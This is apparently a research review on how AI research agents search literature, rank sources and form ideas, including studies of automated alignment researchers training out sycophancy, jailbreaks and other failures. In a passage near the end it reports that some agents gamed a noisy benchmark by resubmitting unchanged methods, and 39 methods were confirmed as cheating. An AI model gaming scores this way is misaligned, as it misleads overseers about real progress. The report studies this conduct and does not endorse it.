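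In the hypothesis experiment, three documents in each world named the right answer and three named a wrong one. In one condition, the user wrote that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with the same questions without a hypothesis.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence |
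|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost accuracy mainly because of what they searched for. When Luna was given the wrong hypothesis, 79% of its queries contained the suggested name, up from 14%, so the keyword search returned documents containing that name. A search engine that compares meanings instead of exact words might reduce this effect. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the opposing documents but often did not open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened them but still gave the wrong answer more often. Xiao and Yu left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because too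 many of its answers were missing.

These results show how a hypothesis can narrow a search, but they don't test trained priors. The hypothesis came from the user, so some models may have deferred to them. The worlds were fictional, so the models had learned nothing about them in training. Xiao and Yu also had models state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only change distinguishable from chance was an improvement. But a model's own hypothesis about a fictional person is a blind guess, and a model might be much less likely to abandon a belief it learned from forty papers.

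A correct prior also helps. Correct hypotheses from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. An agent that correctly suspects M of failing at scale would find the record faster, so removing all priors from search would be a mistake even if it were possible.

### Which results the agent opens

The order of search results can change an agent's answer even when the documents are the same. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the first page of results always showed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document for the wrong answer first, instead of the one for the right answer, made models adopt the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often, although missing responses make the estimate for Fable 5 unreliable. When models received all the evidence in full without searching, order had no detectable effect on nine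 of the ten models. The models also saw different amounts of evidence in the two setups, so the difference may not come from searching alone.

Some models went wrong mainly because they didn't open the right document. When Opus 5 saw the wrong answer first, it never adopted that answer in the 58 runs where it then opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the runs where it didn't open that document. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. An agent's query affects the order of its search results, so a search for "benefits of M" could put favorable papers first and mislead a model that would judge both sides fairly if it read them.

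Search results for papers often show the authors, venue and citation count. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models ten computer science papers at a time and asked which one best addressed a question. They swapped these details between prestigious and less prestigious papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The models changed 39% of their recommendations. Some changes may be random variation between runs, but they went toward the paper with more prestigious details significantly more often than chance. In a pilot with three small models, venue had the strongest influence and institution had almost none. A record of a dead end in a blog post or workshop paper would be at a disadvantage.

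Telling models to ignore prestige only partly worked. A mild version of the instruction made the three frontier models change their recommendations more often. Jinadu and colleagues found that such instructions removed mentions of prestige from the models' explanations much faster than they removed its effect on the models' choices. Someone who checked an agent's stated reasons for opening a paper would therefore underestimate the bias.

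An agent may also begin by looking up papers it remembers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes a study by Algaba and colleagues in which models wrote reference lists and strongly favored highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. A search that starts from such a list would reach the forty papers on M long before the one reporting that M failed.

Models share preferences for certain papers even when they see no sign of prestige. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from three companies random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. The models saw the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and no citation counts, and could cite at most ten papers from each set. The most-cited tenth of the papers received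 23.3–30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices. Between 2 and 20 papers received no citations, though each model had seen every paper about thirty times.

The models mostly favored the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. The best mixture of models still had 55% of the average model's excess concentration. Assigning alignment projects to agents from several companies may therefore compensate less than expected for what each agent overlooks. Eight human experts, one of whom did most of the group's work, showed no comparable shared preference.

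The models favored core methods and theory over applied work, but it isn't clear that training on the literature caused these preferences. GPT-5 mini kept almost the same preferences when it saw reworded abstracts, so it wasn't just matching remembered wording. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed a consensus about which papers to cite or developed a similar sense of what a citable paper looks like.

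### Auditing what a search left out

An agent can describe every document it read accurately and still reach a one-sided conclusion. Suppose six records about M are favorable (+1) and four are unfavorable (−1), for an average of 0.2. An agent that opens four of the favorable records and one of the unfavorable ones gets an average of 0.6, and checking its citations would reveal no error.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, developed a way to estimate the average of the whole collection from the documents an agent opened. A model first predicts a score for every document. The estimate then corrects those predictions using the documents that the agent read:

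estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

m̄ is the average predicted score over all N documents, and K is the maximum number of rounds. Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round t. The agent had a probability pₜ of choosing that document and sₜ of searching for that long. Documents the agent was unlikely to open therefore count for more when it opens them. The researchers also pull the result toward the predictions, because an estimate from a few documents varies a lot.

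On 200 medical review questions, this method had 9.2% less error than averaging the documents read and was 39.4% less affected by the order of the search results. On searches by a public research agent, error was 60.1% lower and the effect of order was 87.2% lower.

The method works only if the collection is known and the agent has some chance of opening every document in it. If trained priors led the agent to queries that could never return the record about M, pₜ would be zero and no reweighting could recover the record. In such cases, Xiao and colleagues report a range instead of a single estimate. If a fifth of the collection were out of reach, the range would be at least 0.4 wide on the scale from −1 to 1.

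The correction also can't measure how much a prior changed a search, because it moves every search toward the same average and so removes the difference between them. Xiao and colleagues show that measuring the effect of a change in how an agent searches generally requires intervening on the search itself. For trained priors, researchers could use SDF to make one copy of a model believe that M works at scale and another believe that it fails, then compare the queries the two copies write for the same task.

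### Ways to widen the search

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to search differently. Xiao and Yu did this with six models that had received the wrong hypothesis, telling them to search for evidence against their leading answer or to open at least one source for each candidate answer they had seen.

| Model | Change in accuracy: search for opposing evidence | Change in accuracy: read both sides |
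|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Instructing Sol to search for opposing evidence, which it had mostly failed to retrieve, nearly eliminated the loss. With the instruction, MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, but the results suggest finding out where a model's searches fail before choosing an instruction. The instruction works only on hypotheses the agent already has. It could lead an agent to the record about M's failure, but not to a better method the agent has never considered.

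The search engine can also use the reasoning an agent writes before each search. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to read this reasoning along with the query. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, one agent reached 68% accuracy with this retriever, 52% with a conventional one twice its size, and 37% with keyword search. If an agent reasons that it will apply M to a large model but types only "M sycophancy", such a retriever could rank the record about large models higher.

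But the reasoning also contains guesses from training. In one of their examples, the agent guessed that a musical style with a "euphoric finale" was progressive house, and the guess helped because it was right. A wrong guess could push the results further in the wrong direction. The researchers trained the retriever only on searches that had ended in a correct answer, so its training data probably contained more good guesses than an agent would make on an open research question.

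Another approach, used in *Explore Before Committing*, is to propose up to five directions, search each one separately and compare the evidence before choosing one. With Qwen3.5-122B, this raised accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of that gain came from running several searches, since choosing the most confident of five ordinary runs reached 58.3%. This approach used about 30% fewer tool calls than five full runs. But the same model proposes all the directions, so they may all miss an idea that its training never suggested.

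Someone can also give the agent options before it forms a plan. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested five models on tasks in which they chose candidates to test using noisy measurements. Three kept re-testing old candidates because they had run out of new ones worth trying. Giving them a list of candidates reduced the re-testing, including on a task built from real protein data. A literature survey could similarly help an automated researcher by naming methods and failures it would not have thought to search for.

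The survey has to come from a search that doesn't share the agent's priors. The librarian agents that wrote a survey for the automated alignment researchers were also language models, and could have overlooked the same papers. A person could compile the survey, or a program could collect every paper that cites the main papers on M, whatever its venue or result. The record of M's failure would probably cite at least one of those main papers, so the program could find it even if no one suspected that M fails.

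## How far do research agents' ideas depart from the papers they are given?

Research agents' ideas usually stay close to the papers they start from. Most keep the research question and change or combine the methods, and ideas from different agents resemble one another more than human-written papers do. The evidence comes from machine learning and general science, so it applies to alignment records mainly by analogy.

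Suppose an agent has found the record that method M fails on large models, along with four other papers on sycophancy. It still has to propose an experiment, and the five papers leave most of the experiment's details open.

### Breadth and distance

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers, called seed papers. The researchers paired five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that organize how a model drafts and revises an idea. A language model then extracted the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, and another model turned each extract into a vector *e* of length 1. Tang and Yang used these vectors to define two measures:

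breadth = average of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) over all pairs of ideas in an area

distance = 1 − e · c

Here *c* is the average of the five seed papers' vectors, rescaled to length 1. Breadth is high when the ideas in an area differ from one another, and distance is high when an idea differs from its seed papers.

The agents' ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers from the same areas. Their average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seed papers. The gap in distance appeared in all 12 scientific fields, and the gap in breadth appeared in all but mathematics.

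Part of the gap in distance probably arises because a human paper counted as follow-on work even if it cited only one seed paper in passing, while the agents had to write from all five. A large distance isn't necessarily good, since a proposal on an unrelated topic would also have one.

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new research question, while 90.4% had a new method. In one case, a seed paper used random walks to analyze networks and another used polynomial functions. Three of the five frameworks generated ideas that combined the two techniques.

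Four of the five models were small and open, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, ran only on a sample of seed papers from 2022. It had the largest gaps from human papers on both measures, with a breadth of 0.518 and a distance of 0.289, so there is little sign that a stronger model would have departed further from the seed papers.

### Does searching take agents further from their starting papers?

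The framework with the lowest distance was a baseline that wrote one idea in a single step and couldn't search for more papers. Tang and Yang infer that literature search helps agents move beyond their seed papers. They write that the other four frameworks could all search, but their appendix describes a search step for only two of them.

| Framework | Search step in the appendix | Distance | Breadth |
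|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step baseline | No | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| ResearchAgent | No | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| AIScientist | Yes | 0.320 | 0.548 |
| Co-Scientist | Yes | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | No | 0.382 | 0.541 |

Agent Laboratory's ideas departed furthest from the seed papers, although its planning stage used only those papers and a dialogue between two agents. Its instructions may explain this better than retrieval does. It was told to produce an idea "unlike anything seen before", while the baseline was asked for one "grounded in the literature". The baseline also had no chance to revise its idea. Measuring the effect of retrieval would require running one framework under the same instructions, both with and without search.

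Agent Laboratory's ideas moved away from the seed papers, but they also had the lowest breadth, meaning they were more alike than those of any other framework. One would expect this if a model that departs from its documents falls back on the same few patterns it learned in training.

### Reconstructing the decisions behind real papers

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' proposals with papers by human researchers. It used 152 papers given oral presentations at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. For each paper, an agent received summaries of the paper's references and a broad research direction, such as "Agent Safety", and had to propose ideas. In a separate task, the agent received the human researchers' idea and had to design the experiments.

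The researchers turned each human paper into a checklist of questions, such as whether an idea identifies a particular gap in earlier work. A language model answered each question with yes (1 point), partial (0.5) or no (0). An idea's score is a weighted average of four parts: the problem (weight 0.20), the gap in earlier work (0.25), the motivation (0.25) and the method (0.30). An idea that gets only the problem right scores 0.20.

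The agents' ideas scored 0.15 on average. Si and colleagues then picked the highest-scoring idea for each paper, and these averaged 0.29. These best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method. Experiment plans scored 0.36. The agents did better on what the experiments should establish (0.52) than on the setup (0.31), where they often used common models and standard metrics instead of ones suited to the question.

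Most of the agents' ideas combined elements of the supplied papers. Si and colleagues checked 20 by hand and found this pattern in 17, but in none of the corresponding human ideas. When they had GPT-6 Astra check all the agents' ideas, it found the pattern in 78.4%.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 without internet access. Si and colleagues chose it because its knowledge cutoff came before the target papers. It wasn't the strongest model available, and the scores may understate what newer agents can do. Smaller tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

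Stronger models also had trouble with a similar task. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the references of 643 papers from six fields. The models proposed five ideas per paper, and 3.4–15.0% of these matched the paper's actual idea, depending on the model and field. But the best model in each field produced at least one match for about 55% of the papers. An agent that proposes several ideas may often include the one human researchers chose, but it may not be able to tell which one that is.

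### Ingredients and defaults

These results suggest the hypothesis that agents take the parts of an idea from the documents and use defaults learned in training for whatever the documents leave open. Given the five sycophancy papers, an agent might combine M with a method from another paper, then test the combination on a popular model with the usual benchmark.

There is good evidence that the papers models are given influence their ideas. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions the same and varied only the papers, which isolates the effect of retrieval better than Tang and Yang's experiment does. Models wrote ideas on 15 machine learning topics, either without papers or with eight papers chosen by one of five retrieval strategies. Ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9%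 less varied than ideas written without papers. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, the ideas were 10.2–18.1% more varied than those written without papers for four of the five strategies.

Wang and colleagues also removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities the model gave to the words of its idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the strongest influence on any of these parts. The paper listed first had 21.7–34.5% of the measured influence even after shuffling, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. A record about M's failure could therefore be in the context and still contribute little because it was fifth in the list.

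Models' tendency to combine the papers they are given appears to be a default learned in training. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified the earlier works that probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works.

| | Human papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
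| Main method is to combine or unify approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The humans and models started from the same earlier works, so those works alone can't explain the difference. The prompt asked for gaps across the papers, which may have contributed, but other wordings gave similar results. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers moved two models slightly further from the human pattern. Reasoning before answering also increased the difference. With it, Qwen3-8B proposed connecting separate lines of work 71.1% of the time, up from 49.7%. Ideas from two different companies' models were more similar to each other than either was to the human idea.

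Agents can also keep to their defaults when a document gives contrary information. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that agents wrote from literature published through 2025 with human papers from 2026. In the area of automated research, building a benchmark accounted for 7% of the method labels on human papers and 27% of those on proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some agents received a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, which showed that only about 11% of papers in 2025 had built benchmarks. The share among their proposals was still 24%. It fell to 13% when agents had different starting points, with each assigned a topic and able to read other agents' proposals. The models in Ashik and colleagues' code experiment similarly kept old habits when given the new documentation.

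Developers may be able to change these defaults through further training. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how the ideas in about 14,000 published papers grew out of earlier work, and used the results to train models to propose ideas. The training mainly improved how well the models identified gaps and chose directions, while retrieval mainly added methodological detail. This fits the hypothesis, but the models practiced proposing ideas and did not simply absorb research records, so training a model on more alignment papers might not have the same effect.

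### Is an idea worse because humans didn't have it?

An idea can differ from the human paper and still be good, because the same references could lead to many other good papers. The human researchers also drew on conversations and failed attempts that don't appear in a reference list. Si and colleagues did not test how well a second human team would reconstruct the same papers, so it is unclear how far below human performance 0.29 is. Zhong and colleagues did compare human papers with one another, using a measure that gives more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. Human papers matched only 10.5–13.9% of the content of other human papers' ideas, and the agents averaged about 18% of that level.

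Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched ideas were overlooked opportunities by having eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, expected success averaged 71 for the human papers, 54 for proposals that resembled a human paper and 47 for proposals that didn't. This gives some support to treating resemblance to human papers as a sign of quality. But the two groups of proposals had almost the same overall ratings (39 and 38), and the reviewers were predicting success, since nobody ran the experiments.

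Similarity to human ideas was a poor guide to which model had the best ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its proposals scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution.

Similar ideas across agents can be a problem even when each idea is good. If a hundred agents all combine M with the same second method, they learn little more than one agent would. The automated alignment researchers may be an example, since nearly all of them used one basic approach to sycophancy.

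### An experiment that would separate the channels

None of these studies can fully separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. The supplied papers were often old enough to be in the models' training data, so an agent could have taken part of an idea from either source. A better experiment would give the same records to two versions of a model, one trained before the records appeared and the other after.

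| | Records not supplied | Records supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff before the records | Neither channel | Retrieval only |
| Cutoff after the records | Training only | Both channels |

Researchers would give every group the same task, such as designing an experiment to reduce sycophancy in a large model, and count how often the plans avoid M or test it at scale. Comparing the columns would show the effect of retrieval, and comparing the rows would show the effect of training. Newer versions usually differ in more than their training cutoff, so the researchers would also need tasks that depend only on older records, which both versions had seen. Any improvement on those tasks would reflect general progress. The researchers could instead fine-tune one of two identical copies of a model on the records, but this may not give it the same knowledge as pretraining.

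Wang and colleagues gave the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families the same papers from 2026, and also tested them without papers. Ideas written without papers were more varied in the newer versions, while the variety of ideas written with papers changed little. Retrieval therefore slightly increased variety in the older versions and slightly reduced it in the newer ones. The quality advantage of ideas written with papers grew by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. But the results differed between families, and the researchers measured the variety and quality of ideas, not whether a model had used what it learned from a particular paper.

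Two other studies split the human papers by date instead. Zhong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a cutoff of March 2026, on papers from before and after that month. Relative to the human level, it matched the earlier papers better in nine of sixteen comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. In *Reconstruction*, single models matched papers from before a common cutoff date 2.7 percentage points more often than later ones. In both studies, the earlier and later papers could differ in ways other than date, which could create or hide a difference in how well the models matched them. The earlier papers in the Gemini test were also published so soon before the cutoff that the model may have retained little of them.

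## What happened when automated alignment researchers were given a literature survey and human ideas?

A literature survey may have helped automated alignment researchers reduce sycophancy, but results varied too much between runs to be sure. Ideas from experienced human researchers made no detectable difference to the agents' performance. With or without those ideas, the agents mostly settled on methods that already dominate the literature. They could have learned about these methods from training, the survey or both.

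The evidence comes mainly from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the closest thing so far to a direct test on alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published it in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title reflects an important limit, which is that every failure in the study has public benchmarks and a published literature, much of which the agents' model had probably learned in training. A literature survey might matter more for an obscure problem.

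### How the system worked

The study covered ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in data the model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

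1. The four librarian agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, divide up the survey. One covers general safety training, one covers methods for the particular failure, one covers its causes and measurement, and one covers recent related work.
2. Each researcher agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
3. It writes a short paper about its top choice, citing at least five works, before it has any results.
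4. A monitor checks the code. The agents may not use benchmark data or train the small model on the output of a stronger one.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it.
6. The agent posts the result and code to a forum that the whole team can read, then begins again in a fresh session with its memory file.

Each team worked for up to 48 hours or until it stopped improving. The forum and memory files held only records created during the run, so the agents could not have learned their contents in training. The survey and the web mostly gave the agents older work, some of which the model would already have learned in training.

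The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which the study calls headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score, which is the baseline, and a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on three to five benchmarks, so one bad result lowers it sharply. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks would score 40% overall, and a method that made no improvement on one of them would score zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure.

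### What a survey entry contains

Each entry describes one method in enough detail for an agent to reproduce it. Agents could add to the survey during the run, and one of the sycophancy agents contributed this entry.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Method | Training a model on its own responses, with guidance from a teacher that stays close to the original model |
| Summary | Two recent works found that this causes much less forgetting of general abilities than ordinary fine-tuning |
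| Intuition | Models forget when training moves them far from their original behavior |
| Core mechanism | The model in training writes responses, and the teacher scores each token |
| Recipe | Four steps, with settings such as the learning rate |
| Applicability | A model of about 2 billion parameters whose general abilities have suffered from a change in its behavior |
| Sources | Works from 2025 and 2026 |

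Work from 2026 may have been too recent to be in the training data of the agents' model, and a survey should help most with such work. The format would also suit the record about method M, since entries had to say when a method would not help, and one could say "fails on large models". But each entry was built around a recipe to follow, so a method that failed everywhere might not get an entry.

### What happened without the survey, the web or the forum

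Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with parts of the system switched off. Each team's score is the best among the first 150 methods it had scored, excluding methods that damaged general abilities. The appendix describes this experiment more clearly than the main text.

| Internet | Survey | Forum | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
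| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| No | Yes, written in advance | Yes | 29.4% |

According to the main text, removing the survey lowered performance by nearly nine points. This compares two teams without internet access, which scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. No team had internet access without also having the survey, so the experiment can't show what a survey adds for agents that can search for themselves.

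The team with neither the internet nor a survey comes closest to isolating the effect of training data. Its agents knew the earlier literature only from training, though they could still read one another's results. They closed 20.7% of the headroom, close to the 23.3% closed by the team that had everything. Taken at face value, the results would mean that knowledge from training was nearly enough for a well-studied failure, and that a prepared survey helped but web access didn't.

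But the numbers are too noisy to support these conclusions. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table. Each figure is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it depends partly on luck. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating across the study.

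A larger version of the experiment could settle the question. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of nine points (an assumed figure), about 16 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Two conditions, with 16 runs each of five agents working for 48 hours, would cost about $31,000, plus the cost of the GPUs.

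### Starting from a human researcher's idea

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They could use AI assistants for searching and writing, but the ideas had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

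The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The human ideas are more informative than the literature survey about the effect of giving agents documents to read. The researchers wrote the ideas for the study, so the proposals themselves were almost certainly absent from the model's training data, even if most of their ingredients had been published. In 30 new runs, the agents received one of these ideas in full, with instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to another approach if one clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores.

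The experiment tests only whether it helps the agents to have a person choose their starting point. It does not show that human research is useless to them. As Chen and colleagues point out, both groups read the same literature in the survey, most of it presumably written by people. Some of the human ideas may also have been poor starting points. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

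A further experiment tested whether different ideas would keep a team's work varied. Its teams all worked on jailbreaks. Seven had no human idea, seven shared one idea among their five agents, and seven gave each agent a different idea. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured diversity as Shannon entropy over a moving window of 11 methods:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

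Here pᵢ is the share of the methods in the window that belong to family i. The entropy is 0 bits if all the methods come from one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common.

The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using almost four families equally. Those with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or almost three families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what results when 10 of the last 11 methods come from the same family. The teams without a human idea finished with the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

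The ideas therefore changed what the agents tried first, as their instructions required, but had little effect on what they settled on. The agents may have returned to approaches that their training favored. They could also have copied the top entry on the leaderboard, which would be a sensible response to evidence. Repeating the experiment without the forum and leaderboard would help distinguish between these explanations.

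### Assigned directions in an earlier study

Different starting points did help in an earlier experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

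In that run, each agent was given a different and deliberately vague starting direction, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). One agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to give some of the training data more weight. A second team of nine had no assigned directions and quickly concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produces itself. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

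| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker model | Jailbreaks |
| Starting point | A vague direction, different for each agent | A detailed human proposal, different for each agent |
| Teams per condition | One | Seven |
| Effect on diversity | Prevented the collapse onto a few approaches | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Effect on score | Faster progress and a higher final score | None detected |

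The vagueness of the directions may explain part of the difference. An agent told to use interpretability tools can try many methods without leaving its assigned direction, but it would have to abandon a detailed proposal that didn't work. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with them. Many of the ideas centered on self-training, and many that sounded well-founded didn't work. This result may not hold for ideas written by humans.

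The problems also differed in how much exploring could help. Published methods for learning from a weaker model had reached only 0.23, so a team that stuck with familiar approaches could miss large improvements. For the ten alignment failures, the published methods were a better starting point, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. Chance is another possible explanation, because Wen and colleagues compared only two teams.

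Wen and colleagues' development work also suggests that how agents find one another's results matters. They tried a database with keyword search, a remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's own workspace. Copying worked best. It let agents browse and come across findings they wouldn't have known to search for, whereas with the remote tool they still typed short keyword queries. Wen and colleagues did not test this at full scale, but it fits the evidence that agents search mostly for what they already suspect. Wen and colleagues also propose keeping the agents' complete logs, including failures, as training data for future agents and as a searchable record.

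### Why the agents converged on published methods

In the later study, 98% of the 216 sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique from a 2023 paper. Of the 125 methods against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues write that the dominant literature drove this convergence, but their experiments can't show whether it did so through training data or retrieved documents. The main papers were old enough to be in the training data, and the librarians had also surveyed the field.

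The rules and the agents' experimental results could also have produced much of the convergence, even if the agents had no preference for published methods. The agents were not allowed to use a stronger model as a teacher, so using the small model's own answers was an obvious choice. With 30 minutes on one GPU, reinforcement learning was rarely practical, and only two of the 1,601 methods in the study used it. Self-distillation, the general approach behind most of the sycophancy methods, also worked well. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the headroom. Adding one form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% for an unrestricted run.

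On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, after the latter began to score better.

How narrow the work looks also depends on how finely the methods are sorted. A chart in Anthropic's (2026) version of the study shows that all 44 methods against reward hacking used the same type of training. But when Chen and colleagues sorted methods into more specific families, the reward hacking team was one of three that kept exploring until the end. On sycophancy, 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run added activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. The agents used it to produce cleaner examples for the model to learn from. This combined two published techniques, the kind of idea that research agents in other fields also tend to propose.

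Human researchers can also arrive at the same methods as the agents. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Both write-ups cited the same paper on this technique, but the agent gave it a different title, year and authors. A model citing from memory could easily make this mistake, but a single wrong reference is weak evidence about where the idea came from.

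Other work on automated research has the same difficulty identifying the cause. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) found that as an agent's code changes became less varied, the descriptions of those changes grew more similar to commonly published machine learning text. The paper notes that this alone doesn't prove the agent was relying on its training.

If the agents on the team without internet access or a survey also proposed self-distillation almost every time, then the survey wasn't necessary for the convergence. A stronger test would be to give some teams a survey that leaves out the dominant method and promotes a less common one that works about as well. If those teams had no web access, couldn't copy from other teams, and still chose the dominant method, training would be the likelier cause.

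### Forcing the agents to propose something less familiar

Chen and colleagues had AI judges with web access rate, from 1 to 100, how surprising each idea was given the existing literature. The human ideas averaged 42, and a comparable sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33. The judges also rated the human ideas as more different from earlier work, 45 to 37.

The researchers then repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking runs with a novelty filter. An agent could train a model only after a judge had searched the literature and rated the agent's idea above 60 for surprise. An agent whose idea failed could try again any number of times.

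| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Headroom closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The agents could therefore produce less familiar ideas when they had to, without lowering their benchmark scores. On sycophancy, the filtered run did better than any of the four runs in the experiment with the survey and forum. However, there was only one filtered run for each failure, so the improvement could be due to chance.

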